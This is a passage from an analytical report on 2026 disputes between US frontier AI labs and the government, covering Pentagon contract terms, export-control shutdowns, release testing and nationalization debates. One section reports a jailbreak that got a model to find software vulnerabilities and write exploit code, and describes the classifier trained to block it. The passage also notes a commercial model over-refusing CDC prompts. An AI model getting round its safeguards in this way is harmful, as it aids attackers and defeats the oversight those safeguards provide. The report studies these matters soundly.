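| Control by outside investors | Weak | Limited | Weak, since the founders hold most votes | Weak, since Musk has control |
| Access to courts | Sued in two courts | Could afford to sue | Could afford to sue | Could afford to sue |

SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches rockets for NASA and the Pentagon, so a quarrel over Grok could have endangered a much larger business. That helps explain why xAI accepted the term. But Musk also seems to have had no objection to it, so xAI might have accepted it even as an independent company.

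OpenAI and Google also had small government businesses, so the size of Anthropic's doesn't explain its refusal. Each company's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.25 percent of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue and about 0.025 percent of Alphabet's revenue, which exceeds $400 billion a year. Both companies have other government customers, but either could have given up the Pentagon agreement with little financial harm. But Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar "any lawful" term for civilian agencies. If it takes effect, a developer that refuses could lose most of its federal sales.

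Anthropic and OpenAI, the two middle-sized developers, make the most useful comparison because they are similar in several ways but gave different answers on the same day. Both sell mainly to private customers, rent computing power from many of the same companies and can pay for years of litigation. Investors cannot easily overrule the leaders of either company.

The existing contracts explain part of the difference. Anthropic's original agreement had no "all lawful use" clause, as Mowshowitz notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, so the Pentagon was asking it to give up limits it already had. OpenAI was negotiating its way into classified work and could present any limit as a gain. The companies also disagreed about who should judge what is lawful. OpenAI leaves this to government agencies and oversight bodies, as its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* explains, while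 Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold whatever the government decided. In the worked example's terms, Anthropic's leaders placed a higher value, R, on those limits. The conditions in the table affect how much a company loses by refusing, but they don't determine what losses its leaders are willing to accept.

Employees had some influence over that decision, but less than in 2018. They and the public helped secure stricter wording at OpenAI within three days, but employees at Google had no visible effect on the contract. Project Maven was a single project, whereas by April 2026 Google's main competitors had already signed, so refusing would have left the business to them.

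### Suppliers that also serve the military

Anthropic could give up its Pentagon contract, but not its suppliers. It trains and runs Claude on computers it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or on chips from companies such as Nvidia, and it reaches many customers through the same cloud services. All four were on the Pentagon's May list. If they had obeyed the secondary boycott as Hegseth wrote it, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and one of its main sales channels at once, even though it earned very little from the government.

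The suppliers had strong reasons to resist. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth at least $38 billion at the February valuation, and both were selling it enormous amounts of computing power. The Pentagon needed the same companies for cloud services and could not easily have punished them all. Both the law and the losses its suppliers would have shared helped protect Anthropic.

OpenAI would have had similar protection if it had refused. Google was in an even stronger position because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers. It would also have been harder to boycott, since other military contractors use its cloud and office software. Google accepted the term, although it could probably have refused with less harm relative to its size than any of the other three developers.

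### Whether a small startup could have done the same

A small startup could decline to sell to the Pentagon as easily as Anthropic could. It would probably attract less attention, since officials have little reason to make an example of a company few people know. Its difficulties would begin if the government singled it out.

Suppose a startup has $10 million in the bank, earns $1 million a month and spends $2 million, so it can last ten months. It sells partly to defense contractors, and a boycott costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If it also spends $300,000 a month on lawyers, it loses $1.7 million a month and runs out of money in just under six months. On Anthropic's timetable, the money would run out in late August, about when Judge Lin entered final judgment and a month before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her March injunction might have brought some customers back earlier, but it wouldn't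 have required any of them to return.

The startup would also have less leverage with its suppliers. A cloud company that owns no shares in it and earns $200,000 a month from it would lose very little by closing its account. If the company did so out of caution over an unlawful order, the startup could be forced to shut down before a judge saw the case. Anthropic's refusal is therefore a poor guide to what smaller developers can risk, especially once they have defense customers.

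### What four companies can't settle

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to refuse, so any trait unique to it appears to explain the refusal perfectly. It was the first developer on classified networks, its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and its chief executive argued with the Pentagon in public. Comparing the companies can't show which of these mattered. It can only weaken some other explanations, such as earning little from the government, where companies with the same advantage still complied.

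The four decisions also influenced one another, so a researcher can't treat them as separate trials of the same demand. xAI's acceptance made Anthropic easier to replace, and OpenAI and Google could watch what happened to Anthropic before they settled their own final terms.

The labs may not have faced exactly the same demand. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight suppliers narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic in February. If it had, some of the difference between how Anthropic and OpenAI responded would come from what the Pentagon was willing to sign. Outsiders can't judge this while most of the contracts remain secret.

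## How security demands reach research and release decisions

A contract sets what the military may do with an existing model. Government needs can also influence a developer's earlier decisions about what to train, study, publish and release. Officials can compel these decisions, pay for them or request them, or the developer can make them unprompted. In the cases on record, officials have had far more influence over how labs release models than over what labs study.

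### Models for national security customers

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, three months after the Pentagon began running it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the company used "direct feedback from our government customers" and limited access to people who work in classified environments. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reports that the models "refuse less" when handling classified material. Commercial Claude might treat a request to analyze a captured bomb-making manual as a request for help with a bomb, though this is routine work for an intelligence analyst. Changing that response generally takes training, so the customers' wishes affected the model as well as the usage policy.

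The government asked for Claude Gov and paid for it, but nobody forced Anthropic to make it. The Pentagon paid the company very little directly, so those payments don't explain the decision well. Anthropic's support for most of the government's security aims probably mattered more, as did the hope of larger contracts. By its own account, the company put Claude Gov through the same safety tests as its other models. The commercial version was still strict enough in 2025 to refuse prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic therefore met government demand with an additional product, without visibly loosening the restrictions on its main one.

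Secrecy rules limit what a lab can learn from classified use of its models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that Claude Gov can run in top secret environments. Anthropic chose to seek clearance for this work, but researchers without clearances can't study how the model behaves there or publish its failures. OpenAI's cleared staff can see more, but they can't share classified details with most of their colleagues. A lab may therefore learn least about its models in the uses where mistakes would be most serious.

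Some government research needs neither a special model nor a change in the developer's plans, because the state buys access to a general tool and decides for itself what to study with it. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff for research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials.

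Some startups, such as Smack Technologies, build models for the military from the outset because they hope to win contracts. But Smack recently raised $32 million, while Anthropic raised about 2,000 times as much in its May funding round. A company with Smack's budget is more likely to adapt existing models to military tasks than to train a frontier model from scratch. So far, startups like Smack have added companies that specialize in military AI to the industry, but they have not changed what the largest labs study.

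### A restricted release that Anthropic chose

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Nothing on record suggests that the government ordered Anthropic to restrict the release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

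The government took an immediate interest in Mythos. The NSA reportedly used the model that month, while its parent department, the Pentagon, was defending Anthropic's designation in court. Judge Lin treated the reported use as a sign of pretext. The agency may only have wanted to find out what the model could do to American networks, rather than to rely on it in an operation. Even so, it could not have learned this from a supplier with a less capable model.

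Mythos probably also influenced policy. Anthropic says it began working with officials around late April on the approach that became a presidential order on June 2. The company's decision to restrict Mythos had given the government an example of how a developer could release a dangerous model in stages.

### Testing before release

The government could already test models before their public release through voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements in 2024, during the Biden administration, according to longform.social (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

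The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went further by telling officials to create a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose to select those partners jointly with officials. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, President Trump had been due to sign a stricter draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

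The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised them by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $550 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if it needed some of that time for its own tests anyway.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary arrangement, including the NSA's tests and a government-managed review period. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without seeing the test used, which would make the result hard to challenge or use in research.

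### The June order to restrict Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed a license requirement on one company, Anthropic. The company had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models without a license, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

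The trigger was a report by Amazon's researchers describing a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no unusual capability, because every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but CAISI's researchers also examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

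Officials relied on a novel reading of export law. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the cloud does not count as exporting it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress thought the department lacked it. The department has often sent similar private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

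Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. But OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and in the same month officials asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed and called this a "short-term step". Officials were evidently worried about hacking in general, but they made a request of OpenAI and issued an order to Anthropic. The difference may reflect hostility, or just timing, since Anthropic's model was already in customers' hands and OpenAI had not yet launched its own.

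Anthropic lost civilian business when the government directed it to suspend access to Fable 5, though it had cooperated with the government and had not refused anything in this case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. It complied with the directive but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

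On June 26 the department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an "18-day standoff". By then Anthropic had changed its product, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

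Anthropic also promised to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities", provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards. This is the clearest documented case of government pressure influencing how a frontier developer uses its researchers and computers. Anthropic did not say how many people or chips were involved, and some of the promises continued earlier work.

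Anthropic already wanted to study jailbreaks and test dangerous capabilities, so these promises are far from the political "pet projects" that R Street had predicted. The company had doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. The pressure probably sped up work that Anthropic valued and gave officials more say in it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic dropped other research to make room.

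### A voluntary system after June

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in early August. The White House still had not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) considered a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what officials ask of a developer or what happens if it declines.

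A developer deciding whether to volunteer now knows that the Commerce Department can shut down a model after launch. On the assumption used earlier, 18 days without a new model would cost Anthropic about $330 million, less than a full 30-day delay would. But nobody could have known on June 12 that the controls would last only 18 days, and a sudden shutdown also harms customers who have built the model into their products. Most developers would probably prefer a predictable wait to that uncertainty. If so, their participation is legally voluntary but partly motivated by fear of a shutdown.

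Developers also restrict models for their own reasons. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it at first limited the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid a disaster. OpenAI might have made the same decision without the June order, but a company that expects officials to ask for a restricted launch can save time by planning one.

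Official testing has also spread beyond hacking. In October the data company Scale, in partnership with the federal testing center, published a test of how much models might help with dangerous chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such tests can influence research without a government order, because developers work to improve results that officials will examine. By early December, a White House group called the SI (superintelligence) Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement closer to supervision of the whole company than to a check on one release.

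### What the labs publish about broken codes

Governments have long cared about cryptography, so the handling of AI discoveries in that field is a good test of whether official influence extends to scientific publication. In July 2026 Anthropic published two such discoveries in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack endangered any system in use.

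On December 5, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

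Nothing in the statement suggests that officials compelled the secrecy. Security researchers usually report a serious flaw privately and wait for a repair before they publish. These flaws are in the mathematics, so no single company can repair them, and replacing the affected systems across the internet will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had a good reason to withhold their methods, whatever the government wanted. The difference between July and December is probably due more to the danger of the findings than to any change in Anthropic's relations with the state.

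The government influenced what the public learned and when. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced on December 2 that "American SI companies" had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm the resulting fears. The labs said they had stressed to officials the need to move "responsibly and quickly". This may hint at a disagreement over timing, but the wording is too vague to show one.

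Secrecy prevents academic cryptographers from checking the findings, learning how the models reached them or looking for related weaknesses. The two companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography, and these may block some honest researchers too. During the Second World War, secrecy orders delayed later inventors by a few years. A similar delay in this field would slow both attackers and people designing safer cryptography. The NSA benefits either way, because it protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes.

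### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law that settles when the government may test or block a frontier model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

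| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, not law | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, not law | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

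The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as bipartisan, though Maloy is its only Republican backer. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

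The MONITOR Act would change release decisions most directly. Hashim and colleagues say it would largely make the administration's current approach official. A developer would know before launch that it needed permission, whereas Anthropic learned this three days after launch. But a license would prevent another surprise only if the law also stopped officials from using export controls on a model they had already approved. A license wouldn't settle a contract dispute either, because the Pentagon could still exclude the developer under Section 4713.

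The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into research. Evaluators inside a company could see experiments long before a product existed, and a limit on the growth of capabilities could determine which models a lab may train. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, so if Congress passed it unchanged in the spring of 2027, they would begin in late 2028. Until then, developers would still face informal requests and the government's existing powers.

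### Harder to exclude, more closely supervised

The ability that made Mythos useful to the NSA also made officials afraid of what others might do with it. A developer with a uniquely capable model is harder to exclude, because the government can't buy an equivalent elsewhere. But officials also have a stronger reason to test such a model early, choose its first users and restrict its release. By contrast, the Pentagon could easily replace Smack, but has little reason to control when the company releases a model.

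Anthropic's lead protects it only until a rival catches up, and OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability critical about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Competition makes each lab easier to exclude, but it doesn't reduce the need for supervision, because officials now have two dangerous models to worry about.

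## Whether private labs should be able to refuse the state

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the Pentagon may stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The disagreement is about what else it may do when a developer won't drop its conditions for selling to the armed forces. Some of the government's critics accept part of its case. Dean Ball, quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, wrote that the military should probably not agree to limits like Anthropic's, and that private firms should probably not seek them. He thought the Pentagon should have canceled the contract and publicly explained why, but done nothing more.

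### Who answers for war

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not a company's chief executive. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute concludes that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, makes the more practical point, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, that someone has to interpret even a simple limit. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defense, somebody has to decide whether guarding an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts, and a supplier that can enforce the limit gets a say in that decision.

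Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, replied that Luckey had merged the question of who commands the military with the question of whether a private company must work for it. In a democracy, people can refuse work they think is wrong. This answers the charge against a company that turns the military down, but it is less convincing for one that takes the contract and keeps a say in how the military uses the product. Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. Thayer could answer that voters who want limits should get Congress to legislate them.

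The accountability argument has a bigger gap. Congress never voted for the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth imposed it by memorandum, after officials in two administrations had accepted Anthropic's limits. He and those officials all answered to elected presidents, so accountability supports the Pentagon's right to change what it buys, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to agree. Voters also can't judge contract terms they never see. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, complained that "some men in a room" were setting the rules for AI in war "with no democratic input", a criticism that applies to both Anthropic's executives and Pentagon officials.

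### A veto over something already in use

A refusal is more dangerous once the armed forces depend on the product. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) presents the institute's position that the government has good reason to worry about a private veto when a company is "materially intertwined" with military operations. Dwarkesh Patel, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, concedes much of this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink while reserving the right to cancel if Musk decides that Congress hasn't authorized a war. Patel says no military could accept such a "kill switch", and that as defense secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms.

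But Anthropic had no such switch, and Wiblin notes that its contract didn't let it cut off service suddenly. The real risk to the Pentagon came from Anthropic refusing to renew the contract, or from later versions of Claude.

A contract can reduce that exposure by forbidding a use while requiring the supplier to keep the service running for, say, a year after any dispute begins. But the forbidden use may then continue for the whole year, so the limit depends largely on the buyer's good faith. Letting the supplier enforce the limit at once would threaten the buyer's operations. No wording avoids both problems, which is a sound reason for a cautious buyer to choose a different supplier.

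After the D.C. Circuit's April order, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military "needs full access" to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That goal requires only taking Claude out of those systems, so it doesn't give the government a reason to do more.

### Power the state won't share

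Some writers think power matters more than right and wrong in this dispute. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, starts from Dario Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that might one day rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. In his view, either the company accepts a subordinate position or the government destroys it or removes Amodei. The venture capital firm a16z asks readers to imagine that a private company had built the atom bomb and would supply the bomb only with a device that disarmed it over cities. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that a state must hold a monopoly on force.

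These forecasts assume that AI will become a decisive weapon and that its developer will keep control of it. Patel disputes the comparison with the bomb and thinks AI is more like industrialization. Industrialization produced terrible weapons among other things, he says, and free countries handled it by banning particular uses rather than taking over every factory. He also expects many companies to have equally good models, so the state can always find another supplier. He agrees that if only one company could build such a weapon, it shouldn't be private. Smith had already argued that several companies would be no better, because each would be a warlord with its own superintelligence.

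Smith's argument has a weak step. A state's monopoly on force requires that no private group can defeat it, and Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance neither gives Anthropic an army nor takes away the Pentagon's. Fear of private power is therefore a better reason to supervise what a lab builds and keeps than to delete two clauses from a contract.

Wiblin made two further objections in March. The first is that a government may predictably crush a company without being right to do so. The second is that if officials had really feared a private superweapon, they would have dealt with every lab, proposed laws and tightened security. Instead, they punished one company over contract terms. The second objection has weakened since, because by December official tests and release limits reached well beyond Anthropic. Fear of the models' capabilities now explains much of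 government policy, although it still explains little about the February ultimatum.

*Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, made the more specific forecast that the company would seek peace because it couldn't afford to lose the government as a customer. Anthropic earns too little from the government for that to be true, and in the fall it was still fighting the designation in court. The paper also cited the state's monopoly on violence, but a forecast based on that is hard to test because it has no deadline.

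### What private limits can do

Anthropic's best argument concerns surveillance that is legal only because it used to be impractical. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, gives the example of a linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. Such linguists are so rare that an intelligence agency would save one for its most important targets. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit without any change in the law. Patel estimates that using a model to monitor America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes the model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (small units of data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million within two years.

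The usual reply is that Congress should change the law. Thompson argues this, as does Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), which is much more critical of the Pentagon. Patel agrees because he expects freely available models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, and the government could then use them without any lab's consent. On that forecast, a developer's refusal delays mass surveillance by about two years at most, which is valuable only if Congress acts in that time. Duffy found that by February 27 lawmakers had produced little more than a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking.

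What "any lawful use" allows also depends on who interprets the law. After 2001 the NSA collected the phone records of nearly all Americans under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because part of it might prove useful, and a secret court approved. This is a reason to want a second party to enforce the limit. But Amodei, who is unelected, would also be interpreting vague words in private.

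Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons rests on the claim that a developer knows how its model fails. This is probably true of many specific faults, but *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer writing as jhallard, suggests that labs often don't understand their own results. It describes experiments that succeed for "inexplicable reasons" and training runs that disappoint until someone examines them in detail. Such ignorance is a reason to keep a model away from weapons, but it also means that a developer's assurance that the model is ready would be less reliable than Anthropic's argument implies. The Pentagon knows more about combat than any lab does, so it would be sensible for the developer to disclose failures and for both sides to test the model.

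The last argument for letting labs refuse the state concerns foreign customers. Duffy argues that other countries trust American technology partly because its makers are free of government influence. Quartz describes the danger as "the Huawei problem in reverse", meaning that if Washington owned part of a lab, allies might ask whether the lab could act independently, as Americans asked about the Chinese company Huawei. Duffy points out that Alibaba's Qwen models are already the basis for more than 40 percent of the new models that developers adapt from existing ones on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. Qwen had reached that share by the time of the dispute, mostly because its models are cheap and easy to modify, so the figure shows that foreign customers have an alternative but not that they are leaving. An ally might also be uneasy about a private American company that can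 withdraw its product on grounds of conscience. A lab's promise is useful to most foreign buyers only if neither the lab nor Washington can easily break it.

### The steps from buying to owning

The government has several powers between leaving the market free and seizing a company, and it has used each of them before. People often overlook these powers when they talk about nationalization.

| Degree of control | What the government gets | US precedent |
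|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Its own terms for what it buys | Clipper phones in the 1990s |
| Regulation | Information, or power over releases | A 2023 order made developers report safety tests |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits, perhaps votes | Intel |
| Compelled supply | Priority for its orders | Defense Production Act orders for steel in the Korean War and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic |
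| Temporary control | Command of a company that keeps its owners | Railroads, 1917–1920, and telephones, 1918–1919 |
| Full nationalization | Ownership and command | Atomic energy, from 1946 |

The precedent that best fits the nuclear comparison is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of nearly all the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. But the government had paid for that industry from the beginning, and the industry had no ordinary customers and no private owners with a trillion-dollar business to buy out. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. A president who wanted to take over a lab would be much safer legally with a new act of Congress.

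The government has moved fastest on equity stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government now owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing companies, often in return for money that Congress had meant to give without taking ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill to take 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies for a public fund. Sam Altman suggested 5 percent from every lab, according to Tom's Hardware. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against government stakes in general, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026).

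The voting power of a government stake in a lab matters more than its size. With half the voting shares, the government could choose the lab's directors, who could drop any usage restriction without the government having to threaten the lab. A 5 percent stake would give the government little formal power, but it would change officials' incentives. At Anthropic's offering price, 5 percent of the company was worth $75 billion. If the Treasury held that stake, another Pentagon boycott would put its value at risk. The stake would also make the government a poorer judge of safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials would have a financial interest in whether they limit a release.

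Regulation divides people who otherwise agree about Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin, one of them, answers that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Patel goes further than Wiblin would like. He thinks a regulator with power over vague dangers such as "autonomy risk" could ban any model that refuses a government order, and that Anthropic was naive to ask for such a regulator. He admits that he doesn't know how to design one that couldn't be abused this way. The three bills in Congress would need safeguards against such abuse, because a licensing power written to stop dangerous hacking could also be used against a model that declines to help with surveillance.

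### What would move Washington further

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts gradual escalation. The government would first demand information about models, then require its permission for some releases, and then tie the labs into classified work and military supply. It would consider seizing the labs only if those measures failed or a crisis intervened. The article lists four events that could speed up the escalation: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

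The forecast rests on the assumption that each dispute leaves officials with more power, and events after June mostly fit it. The first event has arguably happened, with Mythos and then Astra. Military dependence on AI is growing, but dependence on any single lab has fallen since the Pentagon signed up eight suppliers, so officials have less need to seize a lab. According to the journal, labs will most likely stay private and come to resemble defense contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in an emergency.

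Financial trouble could lead to a different kind of takeover. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership if investors lose faith, so that the models serve democratic values instead of profit. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the companies and pay their owners almost nothing. Anthropic has $895 billion in spending commitments, so a rescue is conceivable if its sales fall sharply. The government could ask for board seats in return for guaranteeing those payments, and a lab close to bankruptcy would find it hard to refuse.

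Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Fortune (2026). He had earlier predicted that the public would turn on an industry that took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. A backlash over jobs is plausible, but the poll on military limits suggests that refusing to help the military would not provoke one. Karp also has a commercial interest in the issue, since Palantir sells software to the military. Opponents of state control remain influential among Republicans. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings similar demands for political control.

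### Why a lab is hard to seize

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, which rules out Ackerman's plan. Anthropic's share price around December 1 valued the whole company at about $2 trillion. Temporary control would cost less, but the government would still have to compensate the owners and would inherit contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and foreign customers.

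The staff would be a harder problem, because the government can't buy them. jhallard describes what might happen if officials forced a lab to train a model without its usual refusals. At first people stop working late, and the new model takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four senior researchers resign. They are rich enough to leave, and California law lets them join a competitor the next day. Their teams have to reorganize, and investors begin to allow for political risk. Customers notice that the product is falling behind, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

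This is a thought experiment, and its middle steps did not happen under the milder pressure of 2026. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, and only a handful of people are known to have left OpenAI or Google over the companies' military work. But the government never forced a lab to retrain a model, which is what starts the decline in the thought experiment. Anthropic's staff also had a reason to stay because their company was resisting.

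The scenario depends most on the assumption that researchers are irreplaceable, and jhallard doubts that this will stay true, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that needs 200 particular people collapses under pressure, but one that needs 15 executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control, since officials know how to replace executives. A patient government could therefore gain more by waiting than by seizing a lab now. If that is right, employees protect a lab's independence only temporarily, and that independence will have to depend more on contracts, courts and competition.

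### The comparison with China

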